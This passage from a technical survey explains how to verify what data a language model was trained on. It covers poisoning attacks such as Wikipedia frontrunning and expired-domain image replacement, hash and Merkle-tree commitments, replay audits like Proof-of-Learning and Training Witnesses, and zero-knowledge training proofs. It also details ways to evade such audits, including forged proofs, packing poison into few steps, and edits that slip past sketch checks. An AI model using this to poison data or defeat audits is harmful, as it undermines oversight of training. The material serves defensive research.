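To test whether so few images matter, Carlini and colleagues replaced images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. With 1,000 replacements per target, the model mislabelled six of ten chosen images. In a second test, a safety filter flagged nine of ten harmless images as unsafe. The researchers also bought expired domains from each dataset, served only error messages, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They searched two datasets for signs of a real attack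 and found none.

Language models depend more on text snapshots, which have a different weakness. Wikipedia forbids crawling its live site and offers regular copies of the whole encyclopedia instead. At the time of the study, it copied the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month, going through the articles in a predictable order. An attacker could usually predict to within half an hour when an article would be copied, and insert a false sentence just before. Even if an editor soon undid the change, the snapshot would keep it. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

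They compared these predictions with how quickly editors had undone past vandalism, and estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles. The median across the languages they examined was 8.2%. They made no edits themselves, and expected account blocks and limits on editing speed to keep a real attacker below these figures. An attacker would need far less, since 250 documents were enough for Souly and colleagues. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also cites attacks that degraded medical answers by poisoning 0.001% of tokens.

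### A digest for every item

Carlini and colleagues proposed that maintainers publish a SHA-256 digest of each image along with its address. The download program then hashes each image it receives and discards any whose digest does not match. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets added digests. The researchers also added an optional check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they had recorded.

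The check also rejects harmless changes. If a website resizes an image or saves it in another format, the digest no longer matches. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original digests, so a user who enforced the check would keep a third of the dataset. Perceptual hashes would keep more because they stay the same after small changes to an image, but an attacker can design a poisoned image whose hash matches the original's.

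This drawback helps explain why adoption is incomplete. The maintainers of LAION-400M made the digests optional because many users prefer a more accurate model to a more secure one. Three datasets released after the researchers' paper first came out (MMC4, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC) had no digests. Publishing digests also achieves little if nobody checks them. Two older face datasets had digests, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset verified them.

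LAION (2024), the non-profit behind several of these datasets, computed digests for its largest collection in March 2023 because of this research. It used them again in August 2024 for a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion image addresses. Carlini and colleagues report that LAION's datasets use SHA-256, but LAION's account mentions MD5 and SHA-1, two older hash functions. Researchers know how to create two files with the same MD5 digest. An attacker who supplied the original image could therefore have prepared a harmful image with the same digest in advance, though matching the digest of somebody else's image remains impractical.

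A digest does not prevent frontrunning, because the false sentence is already in the snapshot when the maintainer hashes it. Carlini and colleagues suggest copying articles in random order, or delaying each snapshot's release so that trusted editors can correct it. On English Wikipedia, extending the time for corrections from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50% to 90%.

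### From eight documents to one root

A list of SHA-256 digests for a billion documents takes up 32 GB, which is far too long for a provenance record. With a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, the record needs only the root. For eight documents d1 to d8, the laboratory computes:

```
h1 = H(d1)   h2 = H(d2)   ...   h8 = H(d8)

h12 = H(h1, h2)     h34 = H(h3, h4)
h56 = H(h5, h6)     h78 = H(h7, h8)

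h1234 = H(h12, h34)     h5678 = H(h56, h78)

root = H(h1234, h5678)
```

Suppose the author of d6 wants to know whether the laboratory included it. The author has d6 and the published root. The laboratory sends three digests, h5, h78 and h1234, and the author does the rest:

1. Hash d6 to get h6.
2. Combine h5 and h6 to get h56.
3. Combine h56 and h78 to get h5678.
4. Combine h1234 and h5678, and compare the result with the root.

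If the two values match, d6 is in the tree. The author has learned nothing about the other seven documents except three digests. The laboratory could not produce such a proof for a document it had left out, because it would have to find different inputs that give the same digest somewhere along the path. Practical designs also add one marker to a document before hashing it and a different marker to a pair of digests. Otherwise, someone could present h5 and h6 joined together as a ninth document, because that string hashes to h56.

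Each further level doubles the number of documents and adds one digest to the proof. Since 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion, a proof for one document in a billion needs 30 digests of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. Building the tree also takes little computation compared with training. If D holds 60 terabytes of text, a processor core that hashes 1 GB per second needs about 17 hours. Different documents can be hashed in parallel, so a hundred cores need about 10 minutes if the storage can supply the data fast enough.

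### Proving that a document is absent

A newspaper may want the opposite assurance, that D does not contain its articles. The laboratory can provide this by sorting the document digests before it builds the tree. Suppose the eight sorted digests, shortened to two characters, are

12, 2f, 41, 5c, 88, a3, c0, e7

and the newspaper's article has the digest 9b, which would belong between 88 and a3. The laboratory sends an inclusion proof for each of these two neighbours. The order in which the digests combine on the way to the root reveals each neighbour's position, here fifth and sixth. No position lies between them, so the article is not where it would have to be. With a billion documents, the two proofs together take at most 1,920 bytes.

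This works only if the whole tree is sorted. Otherwise, the laboratory could hide 9b in a ninth position, after e7, and the proofs for 88 and a3 would still pass. Someone therefore has to check the order of all the digests once, though this does not require the text. A sparse Merkle tree avoids the problem by giving every possible digest a fixed position, so an absence proof shows that the article's position is empty.

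Sorting also discards the order in which documents were used in training. A laboratory that wants to prove both that order and the absence of particular documents needs two trees, and an auditor has to confirm that they contain the same documents.

### What the root covers

The meaning of a root depends on what the producer hashes, so two laboratories could follow all these steps with the same web pages and publish different roots, or publish the same root and train different models.

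A root over raw text lets an author check for a page without special tools. But models are trained on tokens, and training programs usually join documents and cut them into pieces of equal length. A root over the final pieces is closer to what W0 was trained on, though an author would struggle to find a page in it. The laboratory can publish both roots with the digest of the tokenizer, so that an auditor can convert a sample of documents and compare the results with the committed pieces.

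Raw text also needs a normal form, a single way to write the same content as bytes. A computer can store "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent, and the two versions have different digests. Normalizing too much creates a security problem, because if the laboratory strips invisible characters before hashing but not before training, an attacker could add a trigger made of those characters without changing the root.

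A dataset commitment needs to cover the order of the documents, because training on them in a different order generally produces different model weights. *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for verifying training, hashes each item together with its position, so swapping two items changes the root. It also fixes the training rules in advance, including the batch size and preprocessing. The commitment needs to cover sampling weights too. If the laboratory trains on Wikipedia five times and other pages once, the model sees a poisoned Wikipedia article five times, although the article may appear only once in the tree. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) addresses this by computing the contents of each batch from a published seed. It can also enforce quotas, such as a maximum share for one language.

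A root over only the filtered data does not show what the laboratory removed. With a second root over the original crawl, an auditor could check that every remaining document came from the crawl and re-run the filters on a sample. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* includes each example's source, licence and a digest of its preprocessing in the value it hashes. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) similarly advises organisations to store a permanently altered item as a new entry and document the change.

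If another model generated part of D, the root commits to that text but not to the model that generated it. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) found that ordinary poison rarely passes from a model into its synthetic text, because few prompts touch on the poisoned subject (at most 0.24% in the collections it examined). The paper also presents an attack that makes the poison spread by attaching it to carefully chosen common phrases. The record for synthetic text should therefore include digests of the prompts and of the model that generated it.

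Some data does not exist when training begins. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a model learns from answers that it writes along the way. The laboratory can commit to the tasks and the program in advance, then link the batches as they arrive. If rₜ is the root of batch t, the running commitment is

cₜ = H(cₜ₋₁, rₜ).

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records a commitment to the data at each training step. Changing an early batch would change every later commitment. A verifier can use these records to check whether a given sample was in the training data. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. The practical version relies on an obfuscated program that signs the records on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge or alter this program,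 which is a strong assumption because the trainer controls the machine.

### Copies with small changes

An absence proof covers only an exact string of bytes. If the laboratory's crawler saved the newspaper's article with one extra space, the digest is different and the laboratory can truthfully prove that the original is absent. Similarly, a dishonest company could reword each question of a medical examination slightly, train on the new versions and prove that the originals are absent.

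A normal form removes trivial differences such as extra spaces. To find a passage inside a longer document, the laboratory could also commit to every run of, say, 13 consecutive words. Ten trillion words would need about 320 terabytes of digests, and a cheat could still defeat the check by changing every thirteenth word. Liu and Sharma use a fast hash that can slide along the text, so a verifier can look for fragments of any document. A reworded fragment still has a different hash.

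Looser matching would find more copies but also raise more false alarms. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) call overlap "a fuzzy concept" in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* and note that a yes-or-no answer about a document depends on the document's length and distinctiveness. An inclusion proof is much stronger evidence than an absence proof because a match shows that the text is in the committed data, while a failed match may mean only that the laboratory stored a slightly different version.

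### Publishing the root before training

Suppose the newspaper accuses the laboratory of training W0 on the newspaper's archive, and the laboratory has never published a root. The laboratory could delete the archive from its copy of D, build a new tree and provide valid proofs of absence. If it had published the root of the original D before training, the new tree's root would not match the published one.

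*OVIG* therefore puts the roots of the dataset and the starting model on a public blockchain before training begins. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), which studies attacks on audio data, suggests a transparency log or another append-only record. In its design, the training program also recomputes the root before loading any data and stops if the result differs from the committed root. This check protects an honest laboratory from an intruder who changes the stored files after the laboratory has committed to them.

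A log entry shows that the root existed by a certain date, but training might have started earlier. The laboratory can rule this out by computing its random seed from the root and a public random number that appears after the log entry. Nobody could have known that seed before the number appeared, so a run that used it must have started afterwards. The entry should also name the model. Otherwise, the laboratory could log the roots of twenty datasets and later reveal only the most convenient one.

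### What a commitment reveals

A published list of plain digests leaks information about a dataset, because anyone who holds a file can check whether its digest is on the list. LAION used the same method to clean its dataset in 2024. Child-protection organisations gave it lists of digests of known abuse images, and LAION compared these with its own digests and removed 2,236 links without opening any images.

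A commitment to private text therefore needs a random number, as in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026). The software company would need a different number for each dialogue, because the first inclusion proof would reveal a shared number and the recipient could then start guessing the other dialogues.

This privacy makes outside checks harder. A patient can no longer look for a dialogue without the company's help. The simple absence proof also fails, because an outsider who does not know the random number cannot work out where a dialogue would be in the sorted tree. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* offers proofs that training examples belong to the committed set without revealing which examples they are.

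Proofs can leak information too. Each absence proof in a sorted tree reveals two digests, so someone who asks about enough invented documents can collect most of the list. A proof's length also reveals the approximate size of the dataset. If a proof contains 30 digests, the tree has between about 0.5 and 1.1 billion leaves.

A patient may also withdraw consent after the company has published the root. The company can delete that patient's dialogue and its random number but keep the digest, so the root remains valid and the digest is useless to an outsider. However, an auditor can no longer read the dialogue or repeat the training steps that used it.

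### What producers publish today

Most producers publish far less than a root. Shen and colleagues distinguish describing a dataset from giving access to it. Access can mean yes-or-no answers about single documents, a sample or the full data. California's generative AI law, AB 2013, requires developers to post high-level summaries of their training data, and the EU has a similar requirement. The newspaper can't use either kind of summary to check whether a particular article is in the training data. A producer could use a root with inclusion proofs to give yes-or-no answers without releasing the full text, but neither law requires this.

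Developers who publish a model's weights usually do not publish its training data. LAION noted in 2024 that three prominent open-weight model families, Llama, Mistral and Gemma, had been released without their datasets, details of how those datasets were assembled, or both. A smaller group of models, including Pythia and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo, comes with training text, code and intermediate checkpoints.

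| What the producer publishes | Example | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| A summary | Disclosures under AB 2013 or the EU AI Act | Nothing about individual documents |
| Addresses without digests | MMC4, OBELISC | Which pages the maintainer listed |
| Addresses with digests | Re-LAION-5B | Whether a downloaded image is the original |
| The full training text | Pythia, OLMo | Whether the released data contains any given document |
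| A root logged before training | Research proposals | Whether a dataset has changed since that date |

A list of URLs does not identify a dataset. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) points out that researchers who use copies of LAION probably have different subsets of it, because many links no longer work. Comparing the Merkle roots of their copies would reveal the difference.

A project that releases its full training text in a Git repository already provides something close to a dataset commitment, the Git commit identifier. Anyone can also build a Merkle tree from the released text. But a root computed after training cannot prove that the project chose that text beforehand, and the commit identifier may not cover the sampling weights or the training order. Nobody seems to have counted how many open projects publish a root before training.

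### Clean data and used data

If D contained 250 poisoned pages when the laboratory built its tree, each page has a valid inclusion proof. The root helps only once someone has found the pages. The laboratory can then search its trees for their digests and identify which datasets contained exact copies, even if it has since deleted the text.

The root also cannot prove that the laboratory trained W0 on D, and neither can a provenance record. A dishonest laboratory could log the root of a clean dataset on time and train on something else. To detect this, an auditor has to check whether the weights came from the committed data, for example by repeating some of the training steps.

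## Checking by replay that the data produced the weights

An auditor can test whether W0 came from the committed data by loading a checkpoint from the training run, training it on the batch that supposedly came next, and comparing the result with the weights the laboratory recorded. Repeating a whole run takes as much compute as the original, so most replay schemes check a small share of the steps and try to make cheating on the others risky.

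### Checkpoints, batches and spot checks

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) described the scheme that many later ones build on. It was designed to let a company prove that it had trained a model that somebody else claimed to own, and to let an organisation that spreads training over other people's machines catch any machine that returned false results.

Each step of training changes the weights according to

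Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η · g(Wₜ, Bₜ),

where Bₜ is the batch, η is the learning rate and g is the gradient, which gives the direction in which the model's average error on the batch rises fastest. Anyone who has Wₜ, Bₜ and the settings can therefore compute Wₜ₊₁. The scheme works as follows:

1. The producer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals.
2. It records which examples went into each batch, with their hashes and the training settings.
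3. It encrypts this log for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a date.
4. The verifier checks where the starting weights came from.
5. The verifier loads a checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next one, and measures how far its own result is from the recorded weights. It accepts the stretch if the distance is below a tolerance, δ.

The fourth step stops a thief from training a stolen model a little further and claiming that the stolen weights were its random starting point. Fresh random weights follow a known distribution, and training soon changes that distribution. In experiments by Jia and colleagues, a statistical test could tell a small image network from a fresh one after seven training steps on average, and a larger network after one. W1 starts from W0 rather than from random weights, so its proof would need an earlier proof for W0.

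To save work, the verifier re-runs only the stretches in which the weights changed most. Jia and colleagues reasoned that honest steps tend to be small and that a forger's shortcuts would produce large jumps. Their image networks trained for 200 passes through the data, with 390 steps per pass, so checking one stretch of 39 steps in each pass would repeat a tenth of the training. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a scheme for outsourced fine-tuning, also uses measurements from the training run to decide what to check. A cheat who knows the selection rule in advance can keep false steps small enough to avoid being checked, which is a reason to choose at least some steps at random.

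Storage is a bigger problem for language models. A thousand checkpoints of a 70-billion-parameter model, at 140 GB each, take up 140 terabytes. A verifier also needs the optimizer state, the running averages that most training methods keep for every weight, which can take up more space than the weights.

### Why honest re-runs differ

Rounding differences between processors accumulate over a training run. *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that the hardware and software details that cause these differences are often not fully known, so a verifier cannot simply copy the producer's setup.

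Jia and colleagues measured the effect by retraining a small network from the same starting weights on the same batches. They divided the distance between the two results by the distance between two independently trained networks. A score of 1 would mean that the two runs differed as much as unrelated models do.

| What they repeated | Score |
|---|---|
| One step at a time, from recorded weights | 0.001 |
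| The whole run | 0.955 |
| The whole run, with the software's repeatable settings | 0.569 |

The repeatable settings slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. For a larger network, they did not reduce the error. A verifier who compares only final weights would therefore learn almost nothing, but replaying a short stretch of training from a recorded checkpoint is a meaningful test. *SciCheck* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and spot-checks short segments whose starting weights and batches the trainer has committed to.

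The tolerance δ must be larger than the biggest error in an honest re-run and smaller than the distance between unrelated models. It depends on the model, the data, the hardware and the number of steps between checkpoints, so someone has to calibrate it for each run. *OVIG* applies its tolerance to gradients instead and allows for the drift that honest parties see on different types of hardware.

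Other schemes try to remove the differences altogether. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024), the trainer calculates in higher precision than the final model needs and rounds the output of each layer. Rounding alone is not enough, because if the trainer's processor gives 2.4999999 and the auditor's gives 2.5000001, rounding to whole numbers produces 2 for the trainer and 3 for the auditor. The trainer therefore logs its rounding decisions so that the auditor can round the same way. The auditor then gets the same root over the checkpoints as an honest trainer and needs no tolerance. But the auditor has to repeat the whole run, and it should follow the log only for values close to a rounding boundary, since otherwise the trainer could use the log to steer the result.

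*OPEN-1B* (2026) uses operations that give identical bits on any hardware, and warns that a single operation that doesn't makes the whole run unverifiable across hardware vendors. The order of the data must match too, but ordinary data loaders produce different batches when the number of processors changes. *OPEN-1B* instead numbers every piece of training text in one fixed sequence and, with R processors, sends piece m to processor m mod R. Piece 6 goes to processor 2 when there are 4 processors, and to processor 6 when there are 8. An auditor can go through the same sequence with one processor.

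### Forged proofs

Jia and colleagues argued that a forger who works backward from the final weights gains nothing, because undoing a training step takes at least as much computation as performing it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, forged proofs without undoing any steps. They started with the final weights, made up a series of earlier checkpoints, and slightly altered training examples until a training step on them produced weights within δ of the next checkpoint.

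The forged checkpoints can be so close together that the distance between neighbours falls within the tolerance δ, and the forged run can be much shorter than the real one. In most of the tests on image networks, forgeries took fewer resources to produce than honest proofs and had smaller reproduction errors. In those cases, a stricter δ would reject honest trainers before forgers.

The attack succeeds because the tolerance is loose enough to accept invented results and because the forger can choose the data. Hashes in the log do not help if the forger alters the examples before hashing them. The laboratory would have much less freedom if it had to log the root of D before training and take its batch order from a random number published after the root was logged. Text may also be harder to adjust than images, because a word cannot be changed by a thousandth as a pixel can, but this is a guess,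 since the tests used images.

Zhang and colleagues considered a thief who never trained the model. The clinic has to guard against a dishonest laboratory that did train W0 and wants to hide some of the data. Such a laboratory would already have genuine checkpoints and would need clean batches that appear to have produced them.

*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang et al., 2022) presented further attacks. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes the weaknesses found in that paper as systemic and says that fixing them sufficiently depends on better understanding how optimization works. It still lists a forgery-resistant proof of learning as an open problem. The original security argument for proof of learning covered only the forgeries its inventors had thought of, so failing to find an attack on a newer scheme is weak evidence that none exists.

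### Looking for traces of the declared data

A model briefly overfits to text it has just seen, predicting it better than similar text from elsewhere. In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed tests based on this effect. The producer hands over its checkpoints and its data in the claimed order, and the verifier checks whether each checkpoint overfits as expected to the batches just before it. This takes much less computation than repeating the training, but *Verde* (2025) classes it with Proof-of-Learning as a heuristic that lacks the formal guarantees of cryptographic proofs.

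Suppose the software company declares 4,000 clean dialogues and secretly trains on another 100. All 4,000 leave the expected traces, so the company passes. The verifier would have to test for traces of text it has never seen to notice the extra examples. Liu and Sharma compared this method with their own on sequences that a trainer had swapped, added or removed, and found that this method could not reliably detect additions. This is a serious gap for the clinic, because poisoning usually works by adding data.

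Replay does not have this gap. If the company adds a poisoned example to a batch, replaying the declared batch no longer produces the recorded weights, so the verifier can detect the addition without knowing what the example was.

### A record for every update

The system that Liu and Sharma present in *Training Witnesses* combines replay with short records of every step, so that the trainer does not have to store full checkpoints. The replay takes place on the trainer's own machine during training, and an outside verifier later reads only the records. The obfuscated program that signs them goes through the following procedure at each step:

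1. It records a digest of the batch, a digest of the optimizer state and a "sketch" of the weights before the update.
2. After the update, it records the new sketch and the new digest of the optimizer state.
3. It computes a random-looking number from these entries, the previous record and a number issued for this run. If the result is below p, the share of steps to check, it selects the step for replay.
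4. For a selected step, it runs the declared update again on the same inputs. It compares the sketch and the full optimizer state, and also records one randomly chosen weight from each version.
5. If the trainer releases a checkpoint, the program records a digest of it and the values of some randomly chosen weights.

The trainer has to commit to the result of a step before learning whether the program will check it. Each record contains a hash of the previous one, and the program signs each record with a single-use key, so nobody can later replace a record in the middle of the chain.

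The batch entry contains a sliding hash for finding fragments of text and a secure hash that commits the trainer to the exact batch. Liu and Sharma also export the update as a self-contained program and measure its size, because a trainer could otherwise hide a dataset inside the training code and declare only clean batches.

The sketch replaces the most expensive part of Proof-of-Learning, the frequent copies of all the weights. It multiplies each weight matrix θ by a narrow random matrix Q whose columns are perpendicular to one another and of length 1:

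r = θQ.

The program then hashes r. As a small example, take a row of four weights (1, 2, 3, 4) and a Q with the single column (½, ½, ½, ½). The sketch of this row is 5. If a cheat raises the first weight by 0.1, the sketch becomes 5.05. To hide the change, the cheat has to lower another weight by 0.1, which means altering at least two weights. With l columns, a change that leaves the sketch of a row untouched has to alter at least l + 1 weights in that row, so comparing a random weight is more likely to detect it.

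The verifier receives the starting weights and optimizer state, the final weights and the chain of records. It checks every link and signature, confirms that the replays happened where the random numbers required them, and computes the sketch of the final weights to find it in the chain. Liu and Sharma prove two kinds of statement about this procedure:

- Completeness: a run without false updates always passes.
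- Soundness: a run with at least k false updates passes with a probability that shrinks as k grows, and final weights that do not come from the recorded run have only a negligible chance of passing.

Completeness requires the replay to repeat the original computation exactly. This is easier here than in the earlier schemes because the same machine runs both.

### How many false steps get caught

Suppose the program checks each step with probability p and catches every false step that it checks. One false step escapes with probability 1 − p, and k of them all escape with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of catching at least one is

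1 − (1 − p)^k.

| False steps (k) | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 40.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63.4% | 99.4% |
| 250 | 22.1% | 91.9% | over 99.9% |
| 500 | 39.4% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |

The formula does not include the length of the training run, so 500 false steps are as easy to catch among a million as among ten thousand. But k is the number of false steps, not the number of poisoned documents. If the laboratory spread the 250 poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues over 250 steps, checking 1% of steps would catch it about 92% of the time. If it put them all in 10 steps, the chance would fall below 10%. Souly and colleagues found that concentrating the documents this way makes poisoning less efficient, so the laboratory might need more of them, though perhaps still in far fewer than 250 steps.

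For a short run, an auditor can replay every step instead of a random sample. The software company's 4,000 dialogues, in batches of 64 and repeated three times, make about 190 steps. Setting p to 100% would roughly double the computation for what is already a small job.

The formula also assumes that a cheat cannot discard an unlucky run and start again. Liu and Sharma have the verifier register each attempt under its own number and treat an abandoned run as a failure. They add that, with p at 1%, a cheat would need about 100 full runs on average to succeed anyway. That figure does not follow from the formula, in which the number of runs depends on k, and it makes registration seem far less important than it is. With 100 false steps, 37% of runs escape, so a cheat who could restart freely would need fewer than three runs on average. With 500 false steps, the average would be about 150 runs.

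Finally, the assumption that a checked false step never escapes holds only for some kinds of cheating. Training on an undeclared batch normally changes the optimizer state, which the replay compares in full, and for such steps the proof supports the formula. The guarantee is much weaker if someone edits only the weights and chooses a change that the sketch cannot detect. A step of this kind escapes with a probability of up to

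1 − p · G/N,

where N is the number of weights in the model and G is the smallest number that such an edit has to alter. If a row has 2,048 weights and Q keeps 1% of that width, or 21 columns, an edit to one row has to alter 22 weights. In a model with 2 billion weights, G/N is then about one in 90 million, and multiplying by p = 1% makes it one in 9 billion. For edits this small, the proof guarantees practically no detection. The case that they do not matter in practice rests on experiments.

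### Tests from 100 million to 2 billion parameters

Liu and Sharma tested whether an attacker who knows the public sketch matrix could exploit this gap. They took a trained model with 100 million parameters and optimized its weights to change its answers on one set of texts without changing its other answers or the sketch. The sketch check caught every altered model that they report. The better they hid the change, the harder it was to alter the chosen answers without damaging the rest. This is encouraging, but it covers one small model and one search method, and Proof-of-Learning also looked secure until other researchers attacked it.

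They also replaced, added and removed training sequences at rates that earlier work had found sufficient for poisoning. Checking 1% of the steps caught these attacks almost every time, in close agreement with the formula. But they spread the false sequences evenly over the run, so the result does not apply to a trainer who packs them into a few steps.

The overheads of at most 19% in time and 11% in memory come from training a 2.02-billion-parameter model on two processors. Splitting a model over several processors favours the system, because it can copy data while the processors wait for one another. The tests covered 100 million tokens, but a full run for a model of this size would need about 40 billion at the 20 tokens per parameter that Souly and colleagues used. The tests therefore measured the overhead per step, not over a complete pretraining run.

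The records grow in proportion to the number of steps, but a verifier can read them on a single processor core without holding them all in memory. Overhead rose fairly smoothly with model size up to 2 billion parameters. The largest models have many times more parameters and train on thousands of processors, where failures and restarts are routine. Nobody has published a test of the system under those conditions.

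### Who performs the replay

The system works only if the trainer cannot break the signing program, which shares a Python process with the trainer's code. Liu and Sharma hide the program's keys by obfuscation and try to detect changes to the surrounding code, which they call a best-effort measure. A trainer who could save and restore the program's memory could repeat a false step until the random number did not select it for checking. A trainer who extracted the signing key could forge the whole record.

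As a test, the researchers gave the program to Kimi K3, an AI model, and asked it to produce a false record that would pass. It had not succeeded after eight hours. They say this was not a professional security audit, and they do not claim the obfuscation is exhaustively secure. Their proofs cover a version that replaces obfuscation with a cryptographic proof of the program's own execution, but they measured speed on the obfuscated version.

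The scheme closest to Liu and Sharma's is one that Madrigal-Cianci and Chordia published in 2026 for decentralized training, in which machines with different owners share the work. It also checks randomly chosen steps, so the same detection formula applies, but it uses saved checkpoints instead of a sketch. Liu and Sharma say this is burdensome for both the trainer and the verifier. Their own system ran much faster in a test with a 100-million-parameter model on one processor, but they compared it with what they call a naive version of the older approach, which copies the full training state, so a better-tuned version might narrow the difference. With full checkpoints, though, a verifier can repeat the steps on its own machine, without trusting a program on the trainer's, and can compare all the weights.

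In *Verde*, the trainer stores and hashes its checkpoints, and at least one other party repeats the training. If their results differ, they use binary search to find the first step at which their hashes differ, which takes about 20 comparisons for a million steps. They then find the first operation within that step on which they disagree, and a referee recomputes only that operation. Gensyn, the company behind the system, says that the correct result is guaranteed if at least one verifier is honest. All parties need operations that give identical results on different hardware, since otherwise two honest parties would also end up in a dispute. The clinic could plausibly find someone to repeat the fine-tuning for W1, but for W0 the honest verifier would have to pay for a second pretraining run.

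### Different data, same update

Replay shows that the declared batch leads to the recorded weights, but another batch might lead to the same weights. For example, suppose a model has a single weight w and an error of ½(w − x)² on an example x. The gradient is w − x, so for a given w, the average gradient over a batch depends only on the batch's mean. With w = 0 and a learning rate of 0.1, the batches {1, 5} and {2, 4} both move w to 0.3. A trainer who used the first batch could declare the second, and replay would not detect the false declaration.

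Thudi and colleagues raised this problem for unlearning, the removal of an example's influence from a trained model, in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021). If a producer who trained on the example can still write a valid log that leaves it out, the log does not prove that the model never learned from it. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) defines such a forgery as replacing points from one dataset with points from another while keeping the updates almost identical.

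A substitute batch that exactly reproduces an update is much harder to find for a model with billions of weights than for one with a single weight. Liu and Sharma's system makes it harder still, because the trainer has to name the batch before the update and the replay compares the full optimizer state. Under their soundness statement, though, an update is false only if the declared batch fails to produce the recorded result, so an exact substitute would still pass as an honest step.

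A perfect substitute would matter less to the clinic than to a newspaper or a patient. If clean batches produce every recorded set of weights, then honest training on D would have given the same W0, with the same behaviour. But a producer could truthfully show that the declared data leads to the model and still have trained on the newspaper's or patient's text.

The clinic loses this reassurance when the verifier accepts approximate matches. A deviation within δ passes in every stretch, and the verifier starts each stretch from the producer's own checkpoint, so it never measures the total deviation. After 1,000 stretches, deviations in the same direction could move the weights up to 1,000 times δ away from what the declared data would have produced.

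## Zero-knowledge proofs about training and model properties

With replay, either an auditor must see the software company's data and weights, or the clinic must trust a program running on the company's machine. Privacy law may forbid the company from showing its clinical dialogues to an auditor. A zero-knowledge proof would keep the dialogues and weights secret and could cover every training step instead of a sample.

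These proofs are also usually short, and checking one takes much less work than repeating the computation. But a short proof does not necessarily hide anything. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that people who work with blockchains often wrongly call any short proof "ZK".

### One training step as equations

Proof systems work with equations that contain only additions and multiplications, so the trainer first has to write a training step in that form. Take a model with a single weight w, which predicts a number t from an input x. Its prediction is w·x, its error is ½(w·x − t)², and the learning rate is 0.1. One training step then becomes four equations, called constraints:

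```
p = w · x                  (prediction)
e = p − t                  (difference from the target)
g = e · x                  (gradient)
10 · w' = 10 · w − g       (update)
```

With w = 3, x = 2 and t = 11, the other values are p = 6, e = −5, g = −10 and w' = 4. The proof takes three steps:

1. The company commits to the old weight, the training example and the new weight.
2. It works out the values in between, here p, e and g, and keeps them secret.
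3. It proves that it knows numbers that match the commitments and satisfy all four equations.

If the company claimed a new weight of 5, the last equation would read 50 = 40, so the company could not produce a valid proof.

Many proof systems encode the secret values as a polynomial and test it at a random point, so the verifier doesn't have to check millions of equations one by one. Two different polynomials of degree one million agree at no more than a million points. If the system picks from about 10⁷⁶ points, a false set of values has practically no chance of passing.

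A zero-knowledge proof of training hides the data and weights but usually reveals the training method, because the verifier needs the equations. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that this method is often a trade secret.

### Why training is expensive to prove

Weights are fractions, but proof systems compute with whole numbers, so most use fixed-point arithmetic, which stores 0.37 as 37 hundredths. Multiplying this by 52 hundredths gives 1,924 ten-thousandths, which the system has to round down to 19 hundredths. The proof includes the equation 1,924 = 100 · 19 + 24 and has to show that the remainder, 24, lies between 0 and 99. The prover can do this by splitting numbers into binary digits and showing that each digit b satisfies b · (b − 1) = 0, which is true only for 0 and 1. A single rounding can therefore take many more equations than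 the multiplication before it.

Comparisons cause the same difficulty. Many neural networks use ReLU, a function that must check each number's sign because it keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. *zkDL* (2023) introduced a specialised way to prove ReLU exactly, both in prediction and in the gradient computation during training.

Language models also use exponentials and inverse square roots. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) handles these with public lookup tables. The prover shows that the input and output appear together in the table, instead of proving the calculation. A table for 16-bit numbers has only 65,536 rows.

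Matrix products account for most of a model's multiplications, but in exact arithmetic a verifier can check a product without recomputing it. To check that AB = C, the verifier picks a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the full product takes about 69 billion multiplications and the check about 50 million. Liang and colleagues use a related method called sumcheck. Neither method works directly on the rounded arithmetic of ordinary training hardware, where the two sides can differ slightly even if C is correct.

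A proof of training also has to cover the backward pass, which computes the gradient and needs roughly twice as many multiplications as the forward pass that produces a prediction. The optimizer adds further operations, such as the square root and division that AdamW, a common optimizer, computes for every weight it updates.

### From one step to a whole run

To prove a whole training run, the trainer reuses each step's commitment to the new weights as the next step's commitment to the old weights. Otherwise, a dishonest trainer could prove many correct steps that did not belong to the same run.

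The trainer can then combine the proofs by folding. Suppose two steps are correct if a = 0 and b = 0. The trainer fixes both values, receives a random number r, and then only has to show that a + r·b = 0. If both steps are incorrect, with a = 6 and b = −2, the test passes only if r is 3. Real systems add correction terms because training equations contain products. After folding every step into the same statement, the trainer gives the verifier one short proof for the whole run.

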